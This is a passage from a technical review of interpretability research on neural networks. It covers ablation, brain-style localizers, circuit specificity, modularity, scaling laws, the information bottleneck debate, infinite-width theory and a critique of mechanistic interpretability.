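The close matches for 19 of the neurons also call for caution, because correlated neurons carry similar information but the team didn't test whether the matching neurons could take over. With so many neurons in the network, even one picked at random might have a close match, so it would help to know how often that happens. Still, the classifier's selection changed so much with the data and the penalty that it was probably picking a few members of larger groups. Huang and colleagues had found similar redundancy among the neurons of GPT-2 XL.

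Neuron 4146 in layer 16 is a better candidate than most. The method selected it in Gemma for both trivia and biomedical questions, and again in MedGemma for biomedical questions. MedGemma is a fine-tuned relative of Gemma, so this is weaker evidence than finding the neuron in two independently trained models. Cavus and colleagues suggest ablating it on its own. If that had no effect, researchers would still need to remove correlated neurons before concluding that it didn't matter.

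## Whether networks divide into modules

A network divides into modules if its parts each serve one kind of task and do little for the others. Finding that a network needs some part for one task doesn't show this, because other tasks may need that part too. For example, removing a computer's power supply stops the spreadsheet program, but it also stops every other program.

Researchers looking for modules need to test at least two tasks. Neuroscientists studying brain damage look for a double dissociation, and the same pattern in a network would suggest two modules: removing one part impairs arithmetic but not grammar, and removing another impairs grammar but not arithmetic. If removing a part instead lowers a model's scores on both tasks by 30 points, the model needs that part for arithmetic, but it isn't an arithmetic module.

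### A method from brain imaging

The brain's language areas sit in slightly different places in different people, so neuroscientists find them with a functional localizer, a scan that compares a volunteer's brain activity while reading sentences with their activity while reading lists of made-up words. Both tasks involve looking at letters on a screen, so the areas that are more active for sentences should be the ones that process language.

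AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, a paper that first appeared in November 2024, applied the same method to language models. They gave each model 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 non-words, and recorded the numbers that came out of every transformer block. A model with 32 blocks and 4,096 numbers per block has 131,072 of these units. The team ranked the units by:

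*t* = (*m*<sub>1</sub> − *m*<sub>2</sub>) / √(*s*<sub>1</sub>²/*n*<sub>1</sub> + *s*<sub>2</sub>²/*n*<sub>2</sub>)

Here *m*<sub>1</sub> and *m*<sub>2</sub> are a unit's average activations on sentences and non-words, *s*<sub>1</sub> and *s*<sub>2</sub> measure how much its activations vary within each condition, and *n*<sub>1</sub> and *n*<sub>2</sub> are the numbers of examples. A large *t* means the difference between the two averages is big compared with the noise.

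When the team set the top 1 percent of units to zero, all ten models did much worse on language tasks. Asked to continue "The quick brown fox", Gemma 2B produced a jumble of word fragments. With the same number of random units set to zero instead, it wrote "jumped over the lazy lamb", which is wrong but grammatical. Removing just 0.125 percent of the units, chosen by the localizer, clearly lowered scores on grammar tests. The units also responded more to sentences than to equations or computer code, as the brain's language areas do.

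This is good evidence that the models need these units for language, but it doesn't establish a language module. People with damage to their language areas can often still do arithmetic and reason about other people. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that a language model without its language units can't do either, because every task reaches it as text. The units could therefore support everything the model does, rather than language specifically.

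Random units are also a fairly weak control. Some parts of a language model are unusually active on all text, and removing them harms everything the model does. If the localizer picked up more of these than random selection did, the damage would look more specific to language than it was.

The team tried two more localizers from neuroscience. One compares hard arithmetic with easy arithmetic to find the "multiple demand" network, which is active during many difficult tasks. The other targets theory of mind, the ability to reason about what other people believe. It compares stories about someone with a false belief to stories about an outdated photograph, which also misrepresents the world but doesn't involve a mind. Only three of the ten models showed the expected damage for the first localizer and four for the second.

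Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) followed up these mixed results in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, using 11 language models and 5 models that also process images. They removed the 1 percent of each model's units that the localizer ranked highest, the 1 percent it ranked lowest, or a random 1 percent.

Removing the highest-ranked units did no significant extra harm. On one set of mathematics problems, removing the lowest-ranked units did more harm. On each of three theory-of-mind tests, removing the mathematics units hurt performance more than removing the theory-of-mind units did.

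Hard arithmetic may activate units that help with any difficult question, including questions about beliefs, so some damage to both abilities would make sense. But that doesn't explain why the theory-of-mind units mattered less for theory of mind.

A more likely problem is that the theory-of-mind localizer uses only ten stories of each kind. With the same difference between conditions and the same variation within them, ten examples per condition give a *t* about five times smaller than 240 do, so noise affects the ranking much more. There is also always a top 1 percent to select, even if no unit in the model is selective. Ten stories may be enough for a brain scan, where neuroscientists already know roughly where to look, but not for picking thousands of units out of hundreds of thousands.

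### Circuits that recur and circuits that are specific

Localizers find units that respond differently in two conditions, but this doesn't show that the units affect the network's output. Circuit researchers start from the output instead. They treat the network as a graph whose nodes are parts such as attention heads or neurons, and whose edges show which parts feed into which. A circuit is a small subgraph that is supposed to produce a particular behaviour.

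Researchers usually check whether removing a circuit hurts performance on a task and whether the circuit can do the task alone. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, also asked whether the model uses the same circuit for different examples of a task and whether the circuit matters more for its own task than for others.

They studied five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters on six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, two tasks that involve finding information in the prompt, and two sets of school science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they scored every part of the model and called the top 10 percent that example's circuit, *C*<sub>*i*</sub>. The parts that appeared in at least half of these circuits formed the task's circuit, *S*. They then measured:

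reuse = average of |*S* ∩ *C*<sub>*i*</sub>| / |*C*<sub>*i*</sub>|

specificity gap = (drop on a task from removing its own circuit) − (average drop on it from removing the other tasks' circuits)

If removing the addition circuit lowers accuracy on addition by 60 points, and removing each of the other five circuits lowers it by an average of 55, the gap is 5 points.

Li and Subramani did this once with attention heads and whole MLP blocks as the parts, and once with individual MLP neurons. They scored the parts with both RelP, which Arora and colleagues used to find their small neuron circuits, and EAP-IG, which is based on Integrated Gradients.

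| Parts | Scoring method | Median reuse | Specificity gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 |

Circuits of attention heads and blocks were consistent but hardly specific to their tasks. Removing another task's circuit hurt performance on a task almost as much as removing that task's own circuit.

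The circuits overlap partly because these parts are so large. Gemma 2 2B has only 234 attention heads and MLP blocks, so a circuit with 10 percent of them has about 23. In the Gemma models, more than 93 percent of the parts that EAP-IG chose were MLP blocks. Gemma 2 2B has only 26 MLP blocks, so any circuit chosen this way has to include most of them, whatever the task. The circuits also overlapped in Llama 3.2 3B, where 17 parts belonged to the circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of these were MLP blocks.

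Addition was an exception. When Li and Subramani removed only the parts of the addition circuit that were not shared with another task's circuit, accuracy fell by 95 percent on addition and by 25 percent on the other tasks. So even at this coarse level, a model can have parts that mostly serve one task.

Circuits of neurons were much more specific, but few neurons recurred from one example to the next. The 4 percent that did recur still came to around a thousand neurons, because a single example's circuit had at least 23,000. Removing them usually did far more damage than removing random neurons, though for one of the retrieval tasks it did no damage. Some of the other 96 percent may be noise, since the method keeps 10 percent of the neurons whether or not that many matter. But reuse was also far lower for neurons than for heads and blocks at every other circuit size the researchers tried.

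A small circuit that works on average across a task can leave out much of what the model does on a particular example. Using sparse autoencoders (SAEs) didn't solve this. In Gemma 2 2B, circuits of SAE latents were about as specific as circuits of neurons and only slightly more consistent.

The two scoring methods produced very different circuits for the same task, which was perhaps the most worrying result. The overlap was 0.23 for heads and blocks and 0.16 for neurons, where 1 means identical circuits. Circuits of heads and blocks that EAP-IG produced for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56, so the choice of method changed the circuit more than the choice of task did.

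### Language, logic, objects and people

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) makes the most detailed case that language models have modules. The researchers tested six models, with 24 to 123 billion parameters, on 46 tasks. The tasks fell into four groups that correspond to different networks in the human brain: language, formal reasoning (such as arithmetic, logic and computer code), physical reasoning and social reasoning.

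Each problem came in two versions with different answers, such as "The actresses" (stand) and "The actress" (stands). The team scored every MLP neuron by:

attribution = (activation on the original − activation on the alternative) × gradient

If a neuron's activation is 2 on one version and 0.5 on the other, and each extra unit of activation raises the model's preference for the right answer by 0.1, its score is 0.15. The team kept the top 0.1 percent of neurons for each task.

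Pairs of tasks from the same group had an average overlap of 12.9 percent, compared with 3.0 percent for pairs from different groups. Overlap here is the number of shared neurons divided by the number on at least one of the two lists, so two tasks from the same group share about 23 percent of their neurons and two from different groups share about 6 percent. Random lists would share about 0.1 percent. The groups are real, but tasks within a group still have mostly different neurons, and tasks in different groups share far more than they would by chance.

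The damage was more specific than the overlap suggests. When the team intervened on one task's neurons, accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 points on other tasks in the same group and by 2.5 points on tasks in other groups. Intervening on language neurons had almost no effect outside their group. The result was weakest for social reasoning, where the difference wasn't statistically significant.

When the researchers grouped the tasks by the similarity of their prompts instead of their neurons, the result was much further from the four groups. This is evidence against the objection that the groups only reflect similar wording. GPT-2, which failed at the reasoning tasks, showed little sign of separate groups apart from language.

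Han and colleagues used activation patching rather than switching the neurons off. They replaced the neurons' values with those from the version of the problem with a different answer, which pushes the model towards a mistake. When they used average values instead in one of the models, the damage within a group fell from 6–33 points to 2–8 points, which was still several times larger than the damage to other groups.

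The scoring formula also limits what the study could find. A neuron that is equally active on both versions of a problem scores zero, even if the model can't read the sentence without it. This may explain why removing language neurons left reasoning almost untouched here, whereas models became incoherent without the units that AlKhamissi and colleagues found. The study provides evidence for modules among the neurons that decide between two answers, but these modules could depend on many components that every task uses.

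The modules also become less distinct as the lists include more neurons. Overlap was 5.4 times higher within groups than between them for the top 0.05 percent of neurons, but only 1.4 times higher for the top 5 percent.

### Languages separate, school subjects don't

Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (*Decodable But Not Detachable*, 2026) found a sharp boundary between kinds of text that have their own neurons and kinds that don't. They measured each neuron's average activity on four kinds of text and calculated the share that came from each. A neuron with an average activity of 6 on Chinese and 1 each on English, Spanish and computer code has a Chinese share of 6/9, or 67 percent. A neuron that is equally active on all four has a 25 percent share for each.

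In three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, between 0.65 and 1.14 percent of neurons had a share above 60 percent for one language or for code. None of the 939,008 neurons had a share that high for any of four groups of academic subjects, such as biomedicine and the humanities. Yet a simple classifier could identify the subject from a model's activations more than 85 percent of the time, so the models represented the subject without having neurons dedicated to it.

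The damage followed the same pattern. Removing the 2 percent of neurons most selective for a language badly hurt that language and barely affected the others. In every model, the damage to that language was on average at least 37 times the damage to the others. For subjects, the ratio was never above 2.4 to 1, a small effect but not zero.

These results conflict less with the four groups of tasks than they seem to. Average activity over a whole question mostly reflects the general character of the text, which is much the same for a question about anatomy as for one about law. Han and colleagues instead measured which neurons affected the choice of answer, and they used much larger models.

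Han and colleagues grouped arithmetic with code because both depend on the same network in the human brain. One of the findings supports this grouping. Removing the neurons selective for code lowered accuracy on school mathematics problems by 16 to 24 points more than removing random neurons, even though the problems were in English, so "code neurons" is too narrow a label.

### Modules that don't line up with neurons

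All of these tests could miss modules that consist of directions rather than neurons. If the directions for two tasks don't line up with individual neurons, removing any one neuron can harm both tasks, while removing one of the directions harms only one task.

In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) looked for modules in small recurrent networks, which process an input step by step and carry information forward. The networks had learned 11 tasks from neuroscience experiments. The researchers concentrated on two tasks with little in common: responding in the direction opposite a stimulus, and judging which of two stimuli is stronger. They scored the networks for double dissociation, with 0 meaning none.

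| What the researchers removed | Network with softplus | Network with tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Groups of directions at right angles | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Groups of directions at any angle | 0.70 | 0.47 |

Softplus is a smooth version of ReLU, while tanh maps every value to between −1 and 1. The tanh network did have modules, but finding them required the right set of axes. Until then, it had looked like a clear case of a network without modules.

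The evidence for larger models is less direct. Saha and colleagues found separate groups of directions for the content and artistic style of pictures, and for the meaning and grammar of sentences. They evaluated these groups by checking whether similar items ended up close together, not by removing the directions and measuring what the model could no longer do. Their result shows that a model keeps two kinds of information apart, which is possible without separate neurons, as the example of academic subjects already showed. We don't yet know whether the model also processes them separately.

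### Looking for modules in the weights

Researchers have also looked for modules without choosing any tasks, by checking whether neurons fall into groups whose members connect mainly to one another. The usual measure, the n-cut, is the fraction of each group's total connection strength that goes outside the group, summed over all groups. If four groups each send 10 percent of their connection strength outside, the n-cut is 0.4. If neurons were connected at random, four groups of equal size would each send about 75 percent outside, giving an n-cut of about 3.

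A low n-cut could just mean that the network has few strong connections. Studies of clusterability therefore shuffle the weights within each layer and measure the n-cut again. This tests whether a trained network is more clustered than its sparsity and weight distribution would predict (*Clusterability in Neural Networks*, 2021).

*Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) compared small image classifiers, pruned of their weakest connections, with 320 shuffled copies each. All the networks trained on pictures of clothing were more clustered, as measured by a lower n-cut, than every one of their shuffled copies, as were two thirds of those trained on handwritten digits. Of the ten networks trained on CIFAR-10, a harder set of photographs, only one was more clustered than all its copies, and five were *less* clustered than all of theirs. Even the clustered networks were "rather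 monolithic in an absolute sense".

These results suggest that training can produce some grouping, at least in small networks on easy tasks, but they don't show what the groups do. Neurons that connect strongly to each other might all serve one task, or they might just be the most active part of the network.

### Training for locality and sparsity

If ordinary training produces only weak modules, researchers can change the training. AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model*, started with an existing model that handles video, sound and text, and gave its units positions on a flat sheet, like a simplified cortex. They then trained it further to minimise:

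*L* = *L*<sub>task</sub> + α*L*<sub>spatial</sub>

The second term penalises the model when nearby units respond differently, and α sets the weight of this penalty. The resulting model, Topo-Omni, developed patches of units for faces, scenes, bodies and written words without being given these categories. When the team suppressed the top 10 percent of face units in the part that processes images, the model lost almost all its ability to identify faces but could still recognise bodies, scenes and objects about as well as before. Suppressing the units for those other categories left face identification largely intact.

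This is much closer to neuroscientists' idea of a module than anything the localizers found for reasoning. The spatial term also didn't measurably reduce performance, since Topo-Omni scored 43.8 percent on a general test and the same model without the term scored 43.7 percent. But the model without the term also had units whose responses matched those of the human brain's face and object areas about as well. The spatial term may therefore have done more to group specialised units together than to make them specialised.

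The other main approach is to make networks sparse. In 2025, researchers at OpenAI trained small transformers in which nearly all the weights were zero. The circuits for simple tasks, such as choosing the quotation mark that closes a Python string, were much smaller and easier to follow than in ordinary models. Small circuits make it easier to check for modules, but a small circuit isn't necessarily a module, because several tasks could still share it.

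### Why a brain might have more reason to divide

Long nerve fibres take up space and energy, so brains benefit when neurons that communicate a lot sit close together. Saha and colleagues point out that dedicating neurons to a function also saves connections, since anything that needs the function has to connect only to those neurons. In an ordinary network layer, every neuron already connects to every neuron in the next layer, and there is no distance between neurons, so there is no similar pressure to save wiring. Topo-Omni's spatial term was a substitute for that pressure.

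Neural activity also takes a lot of energy. The brain uses about 20 percent of the body's energy, and it can save some by using only a small set of neurons for each task. Standard training does not reward a language model for keeping neurons inactive. Evolution may also favor modules because a mutation that improves one module is less likely to break the others.

Ordinary training has a rough equivalent of that last pressure. Each update changes the weights to improve predictions on some piece of text, and if arithmetic and grammar use the same neurons, an update that helps one may harm the other. Han and colleagues suggest that such interference could be enough to produce modules without any penalty for wiring or energy use. They compare the similarity between brains and language models to the separate evolution of wings in birds and bats.

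Comparing language models and brains to birds and bats, which evolved flight independently, is a little generous. Language models learn from text written by people, whose brains already divide up the work in this way.

Armstrong and colleagues offer an explanation based more on the training data. Chinese and English have few words or characters in common, so training on one can leave many of the weights used for the other unchanged. Questions about biology and physics share most of their vocabulary, so training on both keeps changing the same weights. This fits their results, but they compared finished models and didn't vary the training data. A more direct test would translate all the biology in a training set into an invented vocabulary and check whether the model develops biology neurons.

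## Simple laws for training and performance

Researchers who came to neural networks from physics hoped to describe them the way they would describe a gas, with an equation that relates the few quantities that matter and leaves out most of the detail. They largely succeeded for one quantity, a network's average error.

### Scaling laws

A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts text. For each token, the loss is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 10 percent gives a loss of 2.30, and a probability of 50 percent gives 0.69. Researchers average the per-token losses over a large amount of text.

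*Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017) reported that the loss falls as a power of the amount of training data. Two recurrent network designs had almost the same exponent, about −0.066. Making one deeper changed its accuracy slightly but not how quickly it improved with more data.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found similar laws for transformers. If a model has plenty of data and training time, its loss depends on *N*, its number of parameters:

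*L*(*N*) = (*N*<sub>c</sub> / *N*)<sup>0.076</sup>, where *N*<sub>c</sub> is about 8.8 × 10<sup>13</sup>

This gives a loss of 2.38 for a model with 1 billion parameters and 2.25 for one with 2 billion. Doubling the size of any model multiplies its loss by 2<sup>−0.076</sup>, a reduction of about 5 percent. In this example, the typical probability of the correct token rises from 9.3 to 10.5 percent. Halving the loss would take about 9,000 times as many parameters.

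The team tested models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion and found that their shape hardly affected the loss. A wide model with 6 layers came within 3 percent of the loss of a narrower one with 48. Depth seemed to matter a great deal when the team counted the parameters that represent the vocabulary, but nearly all the models fell on one curve once those were left out.

The law is less fundamental than the gas law. *N*<sub>c</sub> depends on how researchers split text into tokens, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that the exponent can differ between ranges of models. The formula also can't hold indefinitely, because the loss it predicts approaches zero and no model can predict text perfectly. Many later versions therefore add a constant for the loss that no model can avoid, and their exponents describe only the loss above that constant. For Chinchilla, a family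 of models from 2022, that exponent is about 0.35, which isn't directly comparable with 0.076.

### What the average leaves out

A scaling law predicts how much a model will improve, but not what it will get better at. Suppose one token in every thousand is the answer to an arithmetic problem, and a model has an average loss of 3 on these tokens. Learning to answer them all perfectly would lower its overall loss by only 0.003. Doubling a model from 1 to 2 billion parameters lowers the loss by about 0.12, as much as gaining 40 such abilities would. The law fits equally well whether the model gains any 40 of them or just gets slightly better at predicting everything.

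The law also leaves out how the model makes its predictions. A model with 48 layers can perform twenty consecutive steps of calculation before it outputs a token, and a model with 6 layers probably can't, yet their losses are nearly the same. The law is useful to engineers because it lets them ignore such details, but interpretability researchers want to know them.

### Why the loss might follow a power law

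In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) are optimistic about finding laws for neural networks, but they acknowledge that no theory can yet reliably predict the exponents across realistic settings.

Many explanations of scaling laws start from power laws in the training data. Word frequencies, for example, follow a power law known as Zipf's law. If a network learns common things first, its remaining loss comes from the rare things it hasn't learned, so the loss may follow a power law too. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) questions whether the data has to contain a power law. Networks trained on artificial data, such as random walks on graphs, showed power-law scaling even when the data had no explicit power law.

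In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) proposed that the law comes from superposition. They modified Elhage and colleagues' toy network to make some features more common than others, and adjusted how many features it stored.

When the network stored only about as many features as it had dimensions, most of its loss came from the features it left out. The loss then followed a power law only if the feature frequencies did. When the network stored every feature, the loss came from interference between them. In *m* dimensions, two directions typically overlap by about 1/√*m*, and the squared error depends on the square of that overlap, or 1/*m*. Doubling the number of dimensions therefore halved the loss, almost regardless of how common each feature was.

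To test this on language models, the team treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature. A model may have to fit more than 50,000 tokens into a few thousand dimensions. In four families of open models, the squared overlaps between the tokens' directions fell roughly as 1/*m*. The part of the loss that depends on model size fell as 1/*m*<sup>0.91</sup>, and the published results for Chinchilla implied an exponent of 0.88. Both exponents are close to the predicted value of 1.

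But these exponents are for width, while the usual scaling law concerns the total number of parameters. To connect the two, Liu and colleagues used the relationship between width and size in existing models, which their theory doesn't predict. Their toy network also has no transformer layers, where a language model does most of its processing. They suggest that the loss from those layers shrinks at a similar rate when engineers balance width and depth well, but they don't derive this.

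Even if superposition explains the law, we can learn little about the features from it, because interference falls as 1/*m* whether the directions represent verbs or colours.

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, came closer to predicting an exponent in advance. They considered models limited by the amount of training data and reasoned as follows:

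1. Tokens that are further apart are less strongly related. At a distance of *n* tokens, the correlation falls as *n*<sup>−β</sup>.
2. A model can learn from a correlation only if it stands out from random noise, which falls as 1/√*P* for *P* training tokens. The longest useful context therefore grows as *P*<sup>1/(2β)</sup>.
3. A longer context makes the next token less uncertain. The uncertainty that more context could still remove falls as *n*<sup>−γ</sup>.
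4. Together, these imply that the avoidable loss falls as *P*<sup>−γ/(2β)</sup>.

For example, if β were 1 and γ were 0.3, 100 times as much text would let a model use a context ten times as long, which would halve the avoidable loss.

The predictions closely matched the results for small transformers trained on short stories and on Wikipedia articles, and Cagnetta and colleagues didn't adjust the theory to fit the learning curves. However, they measured γ using trained networks, because counting every possible long context in the text would be impractical. The prediction therefore isn't completely independent of the networks, although different architectures gave similar values of γ. The theory also assumes that a network quickly learns to use whatever context the data supports, which they expect to be false for shallow networks. The architecture therefore helps determine whether the law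 applies, even though the exponent may depend only on the text.

### The information bottleneck

Scaling laws describe a network's performance. In *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) proposed a more ambitious, general account of how the representations inside a network change during training.

They described a fitting phase, in which each layer gains information about the correct answer, followed by a compression phase, in which it discards information about the input that it doesn't need. The compression was supposed to happen because training uses small random batches of data. Once the error is low, the weights stop moving steadily in one direction and begin to wander, like particles diffusing through a liquid. Many researchers adopted the suggestion that compression is why networks do well on new examples.

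The evidence came from a small network with 4,096 possible inputs, each with 12 binary digits. The researchers measured mutual information, the number of bits of information that a layer's activations carry about the input. They first sorted each neuron's activation into one of 30 equal bins between −1 and 1. If every input produces a different pattern of bins, the layer carries all 12 bits. If the inputs produce just two equally common patterns, it carries 1 bit.

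Saxe, Bansal and colleagues repeated the experiment in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (2019, first released in 2018) and got the same result with the original network's tanh function, which keeps every activation between −1 and 1. When they replaced tanh with ReLU, the compression phase disappeared.

A single neuron shows why. Suppose it multiplies its input by a weight and then applies tanh:

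| Weight | Activations for inputs of 0.5, 1 and 2 | Number of different bins |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.005, 0.010, 0.020 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.46, 0.76, 0.96 | 3 |
| 10 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 (rounded) | 1 |

As training increases the weight, the measured information rises and then falls. With ReLU and a weight of 10, the activations would be 5, 10 and 20, which are easy to tell apart.

The bins are also somewhat arbitrary because the network doesn't use them. In a network with continuous activations and no added noise, the true mutual information is usually infinite, so a finite result depends on how researchers divide the activations.

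Saxe and colleagues challenged the rest of the theory too. Networks trained on all the data at once, without random batches, compressed just as much. Some networks did well on new examples without compressing, while others compressed and still did badly. Hidden layers did lose information about inputs that were irrelevant to the task, but this happened while the network was learning the task, not in a separate phase afterwards.

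During the paper's public review, the original authors replied that their critics "don't know how to estimate mutual information correctly" and gave an example of a ReLU network with both phases (Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen, 2021, *Information Bottleneck*). Saxe's team tried two other ways of estimating the information and still found no compression phase. Another group then applied a new estimator to the ReLU network that Saxe's team had used as a counterexample and found both phases.

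Of 21 studies that Lorenzen and colleagues list, six observed compression, six didn't, and nine had mixed results. Shwartz-Ziv co-wrote one of the six that didn't, a study of infinitely wide networks.

Lorenzen's team avoided having to estimate mutual information by training networks whose activations could take only a limited number of values, which let them calculate it exactly. The output layer always compressed. The last hidden layer also compressed with tanh, but no hidden layer did with ReLU. So the original result wasn't just an artefact of binning, but it doesn't hold for all networks.

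Saturation, the flattening of tanh near −1 and 1, doesn't explain every case of compression. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reported compression with several activation functions that don't level off at both ends. Some ReLU networks also showed compression, occasionally before the fitting phase.

In *Learning is Forgetting*, Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) revived the theory for language models. They studied OLMo 2, a family of models whose developers published copies saved during training. The versions with 7 and 32 billion parameters first gained information about the text to come, then compressed information about the text they had already read. They switched as their loss began to level off, as the 2017 theory would predict. The version with 1 billion parameters completed the first phase but then drifted slowly away from the best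 possible compression.

Across 47 open models, those that compressed more efficiently tended to do better on benchmarks (a correlation of 0.52). Compression may therefore be a useful measure of a whole model, although the correlation doesn't show that compression causes better performance. Conklin and colleagues also had to convert continuous activations into discrete categories, and they treat their numbers as estimates for comparing models on the same data. Large language models may well compress in this way, but smaller ones apparently don't always.

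### Networks of infinite width

Physicists often simplify a large system by treating it as infinite. They derive the ideal gas law for an infinite number of particles, and it works well for gas in a real container. Theorists tried the same with neural networks by letting the number of neurons in each layer grow without limit.

Suppose a network's output is a sum over *n* neurons, with each activation multiplied by a random weight of typical size 1, and the total divided by √*n*. Before training, the random contributions mostly cancel, and dividing by √*n* keeps the output at a reasonable size. Training can change every activation in the direction that helps, so the changes add up instead of cancelling. To change the output by 1, each activation needs to change by only about 1/√*n*, which is 0.01 for 10,000 neurons and 0.001 for a million. As *n* goes to infinity, the change in each neuron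 shrinks to zero, but the network can still learn.

This makes the mathematics much easier. If *f* is the network's output, θ its weights and θ<sub>0</sub> their values before training, then:

*f*(*x*; θ) ≈ *f*(*x*; θ<sub>0</sub>) + ∇*f*(*x*; θ<sub>0</sub>) · (θ − θ<sub>0</sub>)

The gradient, ∇*f*, records how the output responds to a small change in each weight. Because the weights hardly move, the gradient stays the same throughout training. Theorists can therefore calculate in advance how learning from one example, *x*′, will affect the output for another, *x*:

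*K*(*x*, *x*′) = ∇*f*(*x*; θ<sub>0</sub>) · ∇*f*(*x*′; θ<sub>0</sub>)

Researchers can use this function, called the neural tangent kernel, to predict what the network will learn and how well it will do on new data.

The theory is solvable because it leaves out the learning of features, which is what interpretability researchers most want to explain. A network in this "lazy" limit never develops a curve detector or a bed neuron, and uses only the features its random starting weights provided. Real networks change their features during training. When Zhou, Bau and colleagues retrained an image classifier, a unit that had responded to white dogs came to respond to waterfalls. The lazy theory also often overestimates how much data a network needs, according to Simon and colleagues.

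Starting in 2018, several groups found a different limit by dividing the output by *n* instead of √*n*. Each activation must then change by about 1 to change the output by 1, however many neurons there are, so the network can learn features. Later researchers extended this "rich" limit to networks of any depth.

The same difference appears in networks of ordinary size. In one experiment that Simon and colleagues reproduced, a network with 200 neurons learned to imitate a network with three. When the researchers multiplied the larger network's output by 0.1, its weights grew and clustered around the three directions that the smaller network used. When they multiplied the output by 30, the weights barely moved, although the error still fell.

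The rich limit also led to rules for adjusting the learning rate (the size of each training step) as a network gets wider, so engineers can find a good setting on a small model and use it for a large one. But theorists can solve the lazy limit in general, and not the rich one. The theory also describes the neurons collectively, with a probability distribution. It might predict that a fifth of the neurons will line up with a certain direction in the data, but people would still have to work out what that direction means.

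### A mechanics of learning

Simon and colleagues make the strongest current case for simple laws. They argue that researchers are beginning to develop a "learning mechanics", a mathematical theory of how training changes a network. Their evidence includes scaling laws, infinite limits, solvable toy networks, rules for choosing training settings, and similarities between separately trained networks.

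One of the better examples of a simple training law concerns sharpness, which measures how steeply the loss curves in its most curved direction. When researchers train a network on all its data at once with a learning rate of η, the sharpness tends to rise to about 2/η and then stay there.

In a valley with constant sharpness *s*, each training step multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − η*s*, where η is the learning rate. If η is 0.1, the critical sharpness is 20. At a sharpness of 15, the multiplier is −0.5, so each step moves the weights to the other side of the valley but halves their distance from the bottom. At 25, the multiplier is −1.5, and each step takes them further away. In a real network, the valley changes shape as these jumps grow, which pushes the weights towards flatter regions. Theorists understand this balancing effect fairly well, but they can't yet fully explain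 why sharpness rises.

Some of the laws concern a network's internal representations. At the end of training, an image classifier's last hidden layer tends to place images of the same class close together, with the centres of the classes equally far apart. This arrangement would be the same for ten breeds of dog as for ten handwritten digits.

A rule about the first layer's weights, *W*<sub>1</sub>, comes closer to what interpretability researchers want:

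*W*<sub>1</sub><sup>T</sup>*W*<sub>1</sub> ∝ average of ∇<sub>*x*</sub>*f* ∇<sub>*x*</sub>*f*<sup>T</sup> over the data

The left side shows which input directions the first layer amplifies, and the right side shows which ones most affect the output. The rule is approximate, but it often predicts the most important directions accurately. It connects a network's weights to the particular patterns the network uses, although it averages over all the data and doesn't explain what later layers do with those patterns.

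Simon and colleagues restrict their programme mainly to aggregate statistics, and warn that even most of these don't follow a simple law, or don't appear to until someone plots them against the right quantity. Their examples are a selection of the cases that worked, so they show that some simple laws exist, but not how much of a network's behaviour such laws could eventually cover.

They don't expect their theory to replace interpretability. They compare learning mechanics to physics, interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's abilities, personality and goals to psychology. They point out that people train networks to tell dogs from cats in photographs because nobody can write down a mathematical formula that does it. A theory made of formulas probably can't explain what a "dog" feature means either, but it might explain how the feature formed, or when researchers can expect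 networks to have sparse features and localised circuits.

### The complex-systems objection

In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that researchers should mostly stop trying to explain models from their parts. They consider AI models complex systems, in which huge numbers of components interact through many weak, nonlinear connections. Such systems have properties that the individual components lack. Meteorologists forecast the weather without tracking every molecule, and psychologists rarely explain a decision by adding up the contributions of neurons.

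People often can't explain their own decisions. A driver may not know why they chose one parking space over the one next to it, because many small influences affected the choice. Hendrycks and Hiscott see no reason to assume that a model reasons in steps people could follow.

They also doubt that any explanation could be both accurate and short enough to understand. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while a paragraph takes up less than a kilobyte. If a paragraph could capture the model's behaviour, engineers could presumably have built a much simpler model. Researchers could summarise the model's main features, but they would leave out the unusual cases that don't follow simple rules, which are often the dangerous ones.

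As evidence, Hendrycks and Hiscott cite a series of methods that initially looked promising, including activation maximization and sparse autoencoders. In 2023, researchers at DeepMind spent months tracing how a model with 70 billion parameters performed one task, and the parts they identified worked less well when the format of the task changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer a top-down approach that uses patterns of activity across many neurons to detect and control properties such as honesty.

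The argument about length is convincing against a short explanation of a whole model, but less so against explanations of particular behaviours. Arora and colleagues found about 200 neurons that largely determined how a model chose between two verb forms, without having to summarise terabytes of weights. The worry about unusual cases also applies to the alternative, because a single direction for honesty is a summary too and could easily miss an unusual kind of lie.

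Weather forecasters can ignore individual molecules because physics gives them equations for pressure, temperature and wind. Developers have no equivalent variables for predicting what a model will do in a new situation. Hendrycks and Hiscott may be right that researchers should look for such variables at a higher level, but they don't say what the variables are.

### Which level follows laws

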